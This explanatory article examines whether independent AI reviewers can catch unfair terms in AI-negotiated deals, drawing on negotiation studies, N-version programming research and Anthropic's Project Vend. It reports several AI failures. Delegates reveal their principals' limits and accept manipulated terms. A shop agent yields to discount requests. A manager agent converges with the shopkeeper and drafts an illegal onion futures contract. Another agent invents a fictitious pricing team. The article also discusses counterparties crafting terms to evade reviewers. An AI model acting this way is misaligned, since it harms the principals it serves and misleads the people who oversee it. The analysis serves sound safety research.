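# Independent AI review of negotiated deals before signing

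## How a second AI system would check a deal

Independent AI review is a proposed safeguard for deals that AI systems negotiate. Before anyone signs, an AI system that took no part in the bargaining reads the draft and looks for terms that would harm the side it works for. The idea arose because people and companies have fairly recently begun to let AI systems haggle for them over refunds, rents and second-hand goods, and the other side may lead such a system into unfair terms that look fair.

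The principal is the person or group for whom the deal is negotiated. A delegate is an AI system that negotiates for a principal, and the counterparty is the other side, including its AI systems. A reviewer is an AI system that did not negotiate the deal and whose task is to find problems in the draft. A panel is a group of reviewers that examine the same draft. Lawyers have long used "principal" for someone who lets another person act for them. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) applies five duties of human agents to AI systems. These duties are loyalty, keeping within one's authority, confidentiality, candor and diligence, and they do not include closing the deal.

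A reviewer searches for hidden concessions, which are terms that disadvantage the principal and that the principal would refuse if the counterparty stated them openly. For example, a cheap software licence might renew itself for five years unless the buyer cancels in one particular week. A high price stated in plain figures does not count as a hidden concession, even if it is a bad one.

How much a missed term matters depends on whether it can be undone. Someone who buys a bad bicycle loses a few dollars. But two value communities, groups that are each united by a different view of what is good, might permanently settle how to divide a resource or what each may do on its own territory. If a delegate gives away something essential and nobody notices before the signing, there may be no chance to renegotiate.

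### Three forms of review

A principal can send several delegates to a negotiation, each from a different developer, and accept a term only if they agree on it. The delegates see the whole negotiation, including withdrawn offers and the arguments for each clause. However, they all face the same attempts to persuade them, and a delegate that accepts a bad argument can pass it on to the others.

A dedicated reviewer takes no part in the negotiation. It receives the draft, an account of what the principal wants and will not give up, and an instruction to find faults. It is not rewarded for closing a deal. Deciding whether it should also read the negotiation transcript is difficult, because the transcript would expose it to the arguments that may have misled the delegate, but without it the reviewer would miss much of the damage.

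Liu's experiment shows how much damage a reviewer can miss by reading only the draft. Liu ran 17 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) through 1,435 negotiations each, over matters like billing disputes, deposits and private sales, against a counterparty that followed a fixed script. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% breached at least one of the duties of loyalty, authority and confidentiality. Sixteen of the 17 models told the counterparty their principal's limit more often than they agreed to terms beyond it. In a dispute with an internet provider that had offered a $140 credit, one model announced that its client would file a complaint unless the parties settled "at or above $145". The deal closed at exactly $145. A reviewer with only the final text would see a credit within the client's limits and have no reason to object.

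The 48% figure should not be applied to the best current systems. Liu tested no frontier models and set extended reasoning to off or low in the models that had it. Liu also wrote a counterparty that exploits every disclosed limit, which Liu says is harsher than what AI counterparties do today. But the lesson of the billing dispute does not depend on the failure rate. Liu separately tested a safeguard similar to a check at signing, using code to block one model from taking binding steps without authority. This prevented nearly all the unauthorized agreements but did not change the disclosures, because the code did not inspect messages.

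The remaining form is a final check of the frozen text. Both sides stop editing, a reviewer reads the exact version that the parties will sign, and any later change requires a new check. This guards against terms added between the review and the signing. It also catches late edits that look trivial but affect other parts of the deal, as when widening a definition on page two widens an obligation on page thirty. The three forms can be combined, and for any significant deal a principal would probably want the final check whatever else is in place.

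Any check by a second AI system depends on the review having actually happened. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in computer programming, where a model from one provider checks the finished work of a model from another. Under its rules, a call to a second model counts as a trustworthy review only if there is proof that all of the material reached the reviewer, that a usable answer came back, and that the reviewer really ran on a different provider and separate resources. The researchers deliberately injected faults into their own review software and fixed three ways it could falsely report success. In one, which they discovered only after they had begun collecting data for the study, a reviewing program ended with an error but still left behind a well-formed verdict.

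The equivalent for a contract would be a "no objections" from a reviewer that never received the annex. The pilot covered only 20 paired pieces of work, and it recorded what the reviewers found but did not measure whether the software ended up better. It therefore supports the list of conditions more than the benefit of cross-provider review.

### Losses that nobody noticed

Having the principal read the deal may not be enough. The best evidence for this comes from a friendly market, described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the AI company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of 100 dollars. Its model Claude interviewed them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Delegates then traded for a week on the company's messaging system and closed deals without going back to their principals for approval. Anthropic says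 it does not think people should deploy such agents that way in the real world.

The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People exchanged the actual goods afterwards in only one market, which was all-Opus. That market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

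The same items came up for sale several times, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same object. On average, an item sold for $2.68 more when Opus represented the seller and $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer, each roughly an eighth of the mean price of about $20. Some gaps were much wider. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Both average effects are statistically significant, but the completed trades were not a random sample, and Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

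There is little sign that participants reliably noticed the disadvantage. Asked to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), they gave an average of 4.05 to deals by Opus and 4.06 to deals by Haiku. Complaints in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, but Anthropic also had participants rank their whole bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily arise by chance. They could see the outcomes of all four markets when they answered. Still, 28 rankings are too few to rule out that a few participants suspected a disadvantage.

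None of these losses was strictly a hidden concession. The $38 price was visible in the deal, but the seller didn't know that a better delegate would have got $65. A reviewer that had only the text of the deal wouldn't have known this either, so a reviewer needs outside information about prices to catch a bad one.

Other failures are easier to catch. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models bargain with each other over real products such as cars and electronics. Some models acting for buyers exceeded the budget in their instructions or paid more than the retail price, and some acting for sellers sold below wholesale cost. These failures can be caught by comparing two numbers, without a second AI system. Stronger models also got better deals, and the choice of model mattered more for sellers. Changing the seller's model against a fixed weak buyer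 moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model against a fixed weak seller moved it by only 2.6.

In the San Francisco market, firmer instructions did not measurably make up for a weaker delegate. Employees who told their delegates to bargain hard sold no more items than the others and paid no less for what they bought. Their higher sale prices came almost entirely from higher asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent a delegate to trade. The company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

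A reviewer whose design has nothing in common with the delegate's can still miss the delegate's mistakes if both work from the same limited information about the principal. In the book market, each participant ranked ten books, and the delegate's own ranking of them matched its principal's on 61% of pairs, where blind guessing would give 50%. Anthropic reasonably calls that surprisingly good for so short a chat, but it attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to the delegates' limited information about their principals and much less to how they traded. In the earlier market, one employee's delegate bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. A reviewer from another developer, working from the same interview, would very likely have approved the purchase. The obvious remedy is to give the reviewer more information about the principal than the delegate had, or at least to let it ask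 questions.

Neither market was meant to be hostile. The book trade was meant to send everyone home with something they would enjoy, and Anthropic writes of the earlier experiment that "we didn't make our marketplace especially competitive or adversarial". So the unnoticed losses arose between colleagues, and nobody was trying to conceal anything.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI delegates against parties with opposed interests. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 negotiated a rental, it told the other side what the user could pay and which lease terms the user needed. When it gave financial advice, made-up endorsements and false urgency led it to change its recommendation, even though it had a record of the user's need for ready cash. The paper distinguishes leakage, in which private information reaches the opponent, from uptake, in which planted information distorts the decision.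 A reviewer that never talks to the counterparty can't leak anything to it. The reviewer can still suffer from uptake, because the draft it reads is partly the counterparty's work, and a careful counterparty can test its wording on similar models beforehand.

### What independence is worth

A panel of AI reviewers can miss far fewer hidden concessions than a single reviewer. A reviewer's or panel's miss rate is the share of hidden concessions it fails to flag. Suppose each of three reviewers has a miss rate of 20%. If their errors are independent, so that one reviewer's miss makes a miss by the others no more likely, all three miss the same concession in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of cases, or 0.8%. With two more model calls than a single review, the panel reduces the expected number of misses per 1,000 hidden concessions from 200 to 8.

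That depends almost entirely on the reviewers being independent, and there is little reason to expect full independence. Developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods. The reviewers also read the same draft and often the same brief, as in the snowboard example. Error correlation measures how often two systems err on the same items, from 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (always together).

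A simple model is enough to see what correlation does. Imagine that for each hidden concession there is a 40% chance that all the reviewers share one draw, so that they either all catch it or all miss it, and a 60% chance that each draws separately. The error correlation between any two of them is then exactly 0.4. The panel misses a concession if the shared draw comes up bad, or if the draws are separate and all three come up bad:

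0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.008 = 0.0848, or about 8.5%.

About 85 concessions in a thousand get past the panel, more than ten times the 8 expected if the reviewers' errors were independent. The panel still misses far fewer than a single reviewer would.

Adding reviewers beyond the third hardly helps. With miss rate *m*, correlation *r* and *n* reviewers, the joint miss rate is *r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × *m*ⁿ, and only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. If each reviewer has a miss rate of 20% and the correlation is 0.4, a fourth reviewer lowers the joint miss rate from 8.5% to 8.1%, and no number of further reviewers can bring it below 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. A single reviewer with a miss rate of 8% would do as well as any number of these. The money is better spent on lowering the miss rate or the correlation. With three reviewers, halving each one's miss rate to 10% lowers the joint figure to 4.1%, and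 halving the correlation to 0.2 lowers it to 4.6%.

In the model, the remaining 8% represents a shared blind spot, a kind of defect that all the systems in use tend to miss. Real panels may not have this hard floor, which comes from assuming that reviewers sometimes behave as a single reviewer. An alternative model assumes that hidden concessions range smoothly from easy to hard to detect, and that every reviewer is more likely to miss the hard ones. With the same average miss rate of 20% and the same correlation of 0.4 between any two reviewers, a standard version of that model (in which difficulty follows a beta distribution) gives a joint miss rate of 6.8% for three reviewers and 1.8% for ten. The rate keeps falling as reviewers are added, but far more slowly than it would if the reviewers were independent. The correlation between pairs is therefore not enough to predict how well a large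 panel will do. One also has to know whether some defects are invisible to every reviewer or merely difficult to find, which requires planting defects and checking which ones get through.

The value of 0.4 is illustrative, though measurements on real models are also above zero. Both calculations also assume that hidden concessions occur at random. A counterparty that tests its wording on the reviewers' own models would deliberately choose concessions those models miss, so the average miss rate would no longer apply to the terms the panel reviews.

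### A majority or a single objection

Under the any-objection rule, a single reviewer's objection holds back the draft, whatever the majority says, so the panel fails only when every reviewer misses the concession. Majority voting is more familiar, and it suits questions on which each voter is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong and the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful. The search for a hidden concession is different, because if only one of three reviewers spots the renewal clause, a majority vote discards the panel's only useful finding.

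The any-objection rule increases false alarms, meaning objections to harmless terms. If three reviewers each object to 5% of harmless terms, and their false alarms are independent, the probability that none of them objects to a given harmless term is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, so the rule stops about 14% of harmless terms. The table compares the rules under the same independence assumption.

| | Hidden concessions missed, independent errors | Hidden concessions missed, error correlation 0.4 | Harmless terms stopped |
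|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 10.4% | 14.2% | 0.7% |
| Three reviewers, any-objection rule | 0.8% | 8.5% | 14.3% |

When reviewers' errors are correlated, a majority vote is only modestly better than one reviewer at finding problems. Its strength is that it almost never raises a false alarm.

If each harmless term has a 14% chance of drawing an objection under the any-objection rule, the panel will object to between five and six terms on average in a draft with 40 harmless terms. The chance that the whole draft passes without an objection is about 0.2%, whereas under majority voting it passes three times out of four. If any objection could veto a deal, the rule would block almost every agreement of ordinary length. The rule is workable only if an objection pauses the deal and someone then reviews the term.

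A reviewer can give a clause number and a reason with each objection, which makes it easier for another reader to check, for example, whether a licence really does renew automatically. But that reader can also wrongly dismiss genuine objections. If they dismiss one in ten, which is easy to imagine after a long run of false ones, the overall miss rate with correlated reviewers rises from 8.5% to 17.6%, and the panel loses most of its advantage over a single reviewer.

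Whether the stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. If the 40-term draft now has one hidden concession and 39 harmless terms, and misses are correlated at 0.4, moving from majority voting to the any-objection rule cuts the chance of missing the concession by 5.8 percentage points and adds a little over five false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a missed concession does more than about 92 times as much harm as a false alarm. It wouldn't be for a three-dollar bag of ping-pong balls, one of the goods traded in San Francisco. But for a settlement that a value community can never reopen, a miss could easily do that much harm, since a false alarm takes perhaps an hour of someone's attention. If the principal expects five hidden concessions among the 40 terms instead of one, the break-even factor drops to about 16.

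## Independently written programs that failed together: the Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers faced shared mistakes decades before anyone proposed panels of AI reviewers. In N-version programming, a technique from the 1970s, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. Every version runs on each input, and a voting program takes the majority output as correct. If the versions fail independently, joint failures are very rare, as are joint misses by independent reviewers. Some advocates concluded that the individual versions could be fairly unreliable, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

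By the mid-1980s, safety systems already relied on independently written programs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two systems that each used a pair of programs. On the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between the two outputs disconnected the computer control of the slats and flaps. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Both systems resemble the any-objection rule more than a vote. They fail when both programs make the same mistake, and nobody had properly tested how often that happens.

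### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine had 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each write a version of the same program. The students were advanced undergraduates and graduate students. Most had only a few months of work experience in computing, though two had more than five years. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other but let them consult any reference books.

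The task came from an aerospace company. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. To decide, it checks 15 conditions and combines the answers. Most of the conditions are geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results, and a run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before handing it out.

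Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The set was different for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was about 0.07%, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, three on 343, four on 242, and between five and eight on the remaining 119.

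Knight and Leveson tested for independence by calculating how often two or more programs would fail on the same input if they failed independently. Using each program's failure rate, they multiplied the success rates to get the chance that no program fails, added the chance that exactly one fails, and subtracted the total from one. Over a million inputs, this gives about 126 expected joint failures. They observed ten times that many, which is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

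Some pairs of programs had closely matching failures. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed on all of those inputs too. Fewer than one shared failure would be expected by chance. A shared teacher can't explain this, since the two programs came from different universities. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities.

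Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs rounded numbers before comparing them, so borderline cases came out differently. Other programmers, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked whether the angle at one point was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

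Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical computing, and say the specification was clear. The faults that didn't cause joint failures were more like slips, such as typing the wrong index in a list. Programs could also fail together because of different faults, many of which looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later investigated this in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

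### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), worked out mathematically why such shared difficulty matters in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They start from all the programs people might write for a given task and define the difficulty of an input as the share of those programs that would fail on it.

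Take two programs whose authors never met. On an input of difficulty *d*, each fails with probability *d*, and both fail with probability *d*². So for any particular input the failures really are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, and the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of *d*² across all inputs. By a standard identity,

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

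The first term is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose that four inputs in five are easy, with a difficulty of 5%, and the fifth is hard, with a difficulty of 80%. An average program then fails on 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 20% of inputs. Independence would predict joint failures on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The actual figure is

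0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.002 + 0.128 = 13%,

which is the 4% plus a variance of 9%. The reason is that a failure is a clue about the input. Before either program runs, the chance that the input is hard is 20%. Once the first has failed, it is 80%, and the chance that the second fails too rises from 20% to 65%. The error correlation between these two programs is 0.56, although their authors shared nothing except the problem.

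Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an aircraft flown by computer. Any programmer will find it harder to handle the inputs from landing in severe wind shear than those from level flight in good weather.

When some inputs are harder than others, a voting system can need many more programs to reach the same reliability. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and calculated how many must vote to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Five are enough if the programs fail independently, but 17 are needed under the spread of difficulty they chose as reasonable. They had no data on real difficulty, so the 17 is only an illustration.

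Their analysis also shows that adding programs to a majority vote makes it less reliable on any input that more than half of the programs get wrong. On the hard inputs above, one program fails 80% of the time, a majority vote of three fails 90% of the time and a vote of five 94%. The chance that every program fails drops to 51% with three programs and 33% with five. So if most reviewers miss certain hidden concessions, a larger panel is more likely to catch them under the any-objection rule but less likely to under a majority vote.

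### Different methods instead of different people

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the authors work in the same general way, so that an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the rest. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. A project manager can make one team use a different programming language or a different way of testing, and each method then has its own pattern of difficulty. For one program written by method A and one by method B, the formula becomes

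P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Here is an example with two equally common kinds of input:

| | First kind of input | Second kind of input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program by method A fails | 10% | 30% | 20% |
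| One program by method B fails | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Two programs by method A both fail | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| One by A and one by B both fail | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Independence would give 4%, so the mixed pair does better than independent programs would.

Whether this happens in practice is less clear. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Littlewood and Miller looked for it in two sets of data. The correlation was positive in the programs from the 1986 experiment and negative in the other set, a case described in the review as rather contrived. According to the review, a second method can also be so much less reliable than the first that two programs by the better method would do better than a mixed pair. Mixing equally good methods is only certain to help when one correct program is enough. With a two-out-of-three vote, one can construct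 cases in which mixing methods makes the system worse.

### The dispute and the later evidence

The experiment annoyed some of the developers of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students argued in several papers that Knight and Leveson had tested their own "casual programming process" and not the real technique. They said that the specification was only six pages long, the testing was inadequate, and the programmers had followed no formal rules for communication. They pointed to a later UCLA study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

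Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that the UCLA team had published no failure rates. They said the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. They also argued that their short specification left the choice of algorithms open, while UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms and so made the programs more alike.

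The reply is convincing on most of this, but the experiment was still limited to students and one small program, and Knight and Leveson had said themselves that the result might not extend to other programs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by a NASA group led by Eckhardt, describes a second experiment that gave the result better support. It used 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part. The programs' failures were again not independent.

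In both experiments, however, redundancy greatly reduced the average failure rate. In the 1986 data, it fell from 0.07% for single programs to 0.004% for groups of three that voted, and in NASA's it fell from 0.6% to 0.02%. Littlewood and colleagues note that some of the 1986 groups were still considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI systems that write software. They combined five such tools with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry check of 200 tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The shared failures again came from errors in geometry. Many programs drew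 the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. When the points form a long, flat triangle, the first circle is much bigger.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they present as strong evidence for the technique. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the failures and the other 47 average about 173. Some 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, with a maximum of 419. The groups that failed were those in which at least two of the three programs made the circle mistake. None of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex tool that passed the entry check failed, so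 a principal who could have identified the best tool in advance would not have needed a vote.

A broader test had less favourable results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 mostly small or older models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. The figure was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. The programs' failures overlapped most on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum size.

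### From accidents to deliberate concealment

Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies directly to a panel of AI reviewers, with each clause in a draft as an input. It doesn't depend on the reviewers having common training data. Even if their developers had nothing in common, every reviewer would find it harder to spot a concession that emerges only when three definitions far apart in the draft are read together than to spot a wrong date.

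Only a test of the whole panel can show how often it misses a concession, and such a test takes many trials. By the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues use, 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that for software on which lives depend, no feasible amount of testing can establish the required reliability or justify the assumption that programs fail independently.

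Littlewood and Miller's result suggests using reviewers from different developers and also giving them different tasks. For example, one could compare each clause with the principal's instructions, while another works out what each side would own after ten years if the other used every right the draft gives it. The second reviewer may easily spot a harmful term that looks harmless when read.

The programmers in these experiments made their mistakes by accident, and the test inputs were randomly generated, whereas a counterparty in a negotiation may choose its terms to get past the reviewers. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that the basic insights about redundancy also hold in security, where there is an attacker. The formulas still work, but the attacker chooses the mix of easy and hard cases.

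In the first example, two reviewers with those failure rates would both miss 13% of randomly occurring concessions. If the counterparty writes only the hard kind, they would both miss 64%. The error correlation would then be zero, because all the cases are equally hard. A low measured correlation is therefore not reassuring if the miss rate has risen.

Different methods become more valuable in this situation. In the table, replacing one of two method A reviewers with a method B reviewer cuts joint misses from 5% to 3% when concessions occur at random. A counterparty that knows method A's weaknesses would write only the second kind of term and get 9% past two method A reviewers, but no more than 3% past the mixed pair. The 3% limit holds only until the counterparty finds a third kind of term that both methods handle badly.

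## A manager and a shopkeeper on the same model: Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with real customers and real money, where one AI system made the deals and another approved them. Both systems were copies of the same model, whereas Knight and Leveson's programmers were at least different people.

The shop opened in spring 2025 with a single agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through Anthropic's messaging system. The customers were the company's employees, and many tried to talk Claudius into bad deals. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* report on this first phase, Claudius handed out discount codes on request, sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and gave one away. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little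 sense because 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree.

For phase two, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, moved the shop to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5) and gave it better tools. They also added a manager named Seymour Cash, a second agent running on the same model. The shopkeeper was a delegate, and the manager was the closest thing the shop had to a reviewer. The manager set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and the shopkeeper reported back in a private channel. In one message, the manager required its approval for all financial decisions and prohibited margins below 50%. The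 same message set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, when the shop had taken in about $2,650.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. The manager refused over a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

That figure is not a miss rate, because some of the requests were presumably reasonable, such as a refund for an order that never came, and Anthropic does not report how many. The manager also saw only the requests that the shopkeeper forwarded. If both agents were lenient with the same kinds of customer, the manager would mostly have seen requests on which it was lenient too. Similarly, in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis, an input on which one program fails is more likely to be hard for other programs.

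The manager's judgment may have had little to do with the fall in discounts. Over the same months, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper stricter instructions and let it see what it had paid for each item, and the employees were getting tired of haggling. Anthropic had no second shop without a manager to compare with.

Meanwhile, the number of refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount gives up part of the price, but Anthropic counts a refund or credit as giving up all of it. Suppose everything in a hypothetical shop costs $10, and each month the shop grants 50 discounts of 20% and five full refunds. It gives up 50 × $2 + 5 × $10 = $150. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, it gives up 10 × $2 + 15 × $10 = $170. Anthropic doesn't publish the amounts needed to calculate this for the real shop, but it concludes that the business may have started making money in spite of the manager.

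The same thing could happen in any negotiation. A counterparty that can't get a lower price can seek the same value through a credit, a longer warranty or a looser cancellation clause. A reviewer that watches one kind of concession will miss this unless it also adds up the cost of the whole deal.

### The onion contract

Anthropic reports that a product engineer asked the shopkeeper to fix a price in advance for a bulk purchase of onions the following January. Neither agent saw a problem. The manager called the idea brilliant, suggested using it for other bulk goods and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the January price and the agreed price in cash. The shop would therefore be betting on the price of onions without handling any. It would owe the engineer $100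 if the January price was 90 cents a pound, and the engineer would owe it $60 if the price was 50 cents.

Another employee then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Anthropic reads the law the same way. The manager cancelled the plan and apologized for "the initial overreach".

The problem came from a little-known law, not from anything hidden in the wording, so a reviewer that compared the terms with the shop's instructions would have found nothing wrong. By this point the manager was also writing the terms itself instead of reviewing them, and no other agent had the job of checking them.

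It's unclear whether the model didn't know about the law or knew and failed to think of it. The manager's message covers suppliers and prices but not legality. A fresh copy of the same model, asked only whether the contract could be illegal, might have named the Act immediately. If so, asking that question would have helped the shop more than switching models. Anthropic doesn't report asking a fresh copy.

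### Was the shared model to blame?

Anthropic writes that the manager "shared many of the deficiencies and blind spots" of the shopkeeper, which it thinks makes sense given that both ran on the same model. This is plausible, but neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs reports a run with a manager from another developer, and there are other explanations for the same results.

The manager had a revenue target, ran the business with the shopkeeper, and talked with it constantly. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund say they had prompted the manager to be "super capitalistic". Backlund recalls that it started out tough but made exceptions when the shopkeeper explained that a customer was in a difficult situation, and that after enough messages the two would hold the same view. Some conversations went on all night and ended in exchanges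 about "eternal transcendence". A reviewer that reads a draft once and gets no replies from the delegate avoids this kind of pressure, whatever model it runs on.

When the interviewers asked whether the model or the prompt was at fault, Petersson said, "I don't know". He guessed that both agents were still fundamentally helpful assistants, and that hours of talking to each other brought this out.

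Eagerness to please isn't specific to one developer's models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines and six models, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, and describes all the agents as "very sycophantic". One agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. When asked who made sure prices were fair, it invented a pricing team of four named people and said at least two of them reviewed every change. A manager running on an OpenAI model might therefore have granted many of the same favors.

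The underlying model seems to have been only part of the problem, since changing the instructions also helped. Anthropic says that more forceful prompts fixed some of the manager's faults and reduced the shopkeeper's unwise discounts. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether a plan was feasible could counteract the stream of exploitative requests.

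Researchers have run the missing comparison on other material, mostly computer code, and the results support Anthropic's explanation only in part. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 programs, tutorials and talks written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A single review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude in a fresh session. One review by each model together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two by Claude found 64. However, the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a more capable reviewer, not from using two different models. The scoring program may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because many of Claude's reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean.

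Review can help even when the reviewer and the author are the same model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs and repaired 21 that had failed while breaking 6 that had worked. Claude Opus 4.7 had no net gain from reviewing its own programs, repairing 3 and breaking 3. Having GPT-5.5 review Claude's programs instead made the results worse, with 3 repaired and 13 broken.

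Strictness seems to depend on the model. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed correct and incorrect programs. Seven, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the incorrect programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. None could tell correct programs from incorrect ones well enough to serve as a check. If this pattern carries over to shopkeeping, an OpenAI manager would have refused more requests, but many of the refusals would have been mistakes.

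A better test of the shop would replay the manager's decisions with four reviewers, two running on the shopkeeper's model and two on another developer's. In each pair, one reviewer would talk with the shopkeeper as a colleague, and the other would see only the request. People would first have to mark which requests deserved approval. Anthropic re-ran its book market dozens of times, so it could run this test too.

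### Procedures instead of a second opinion

Anthropic lists required procedures among the changes that helped most, and says the manager wasn't much help and may even have been a hindrance. In phase one, the shopkeeper answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, it had instructions to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. The ranking is Anthropic's judgment, because the company gives no separate figure for this effect and the research tools used in the procedure had improved at the same time.

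There is good reason to expect it, though. The manager mostly had to rely on the shopkeeper's account of a customer, and a sympathetic account was often enough to persuade it. A price check adds a fact from outside the conversation, such as the wholesale price of a tungsten cube, which the customer's story doesn't change.

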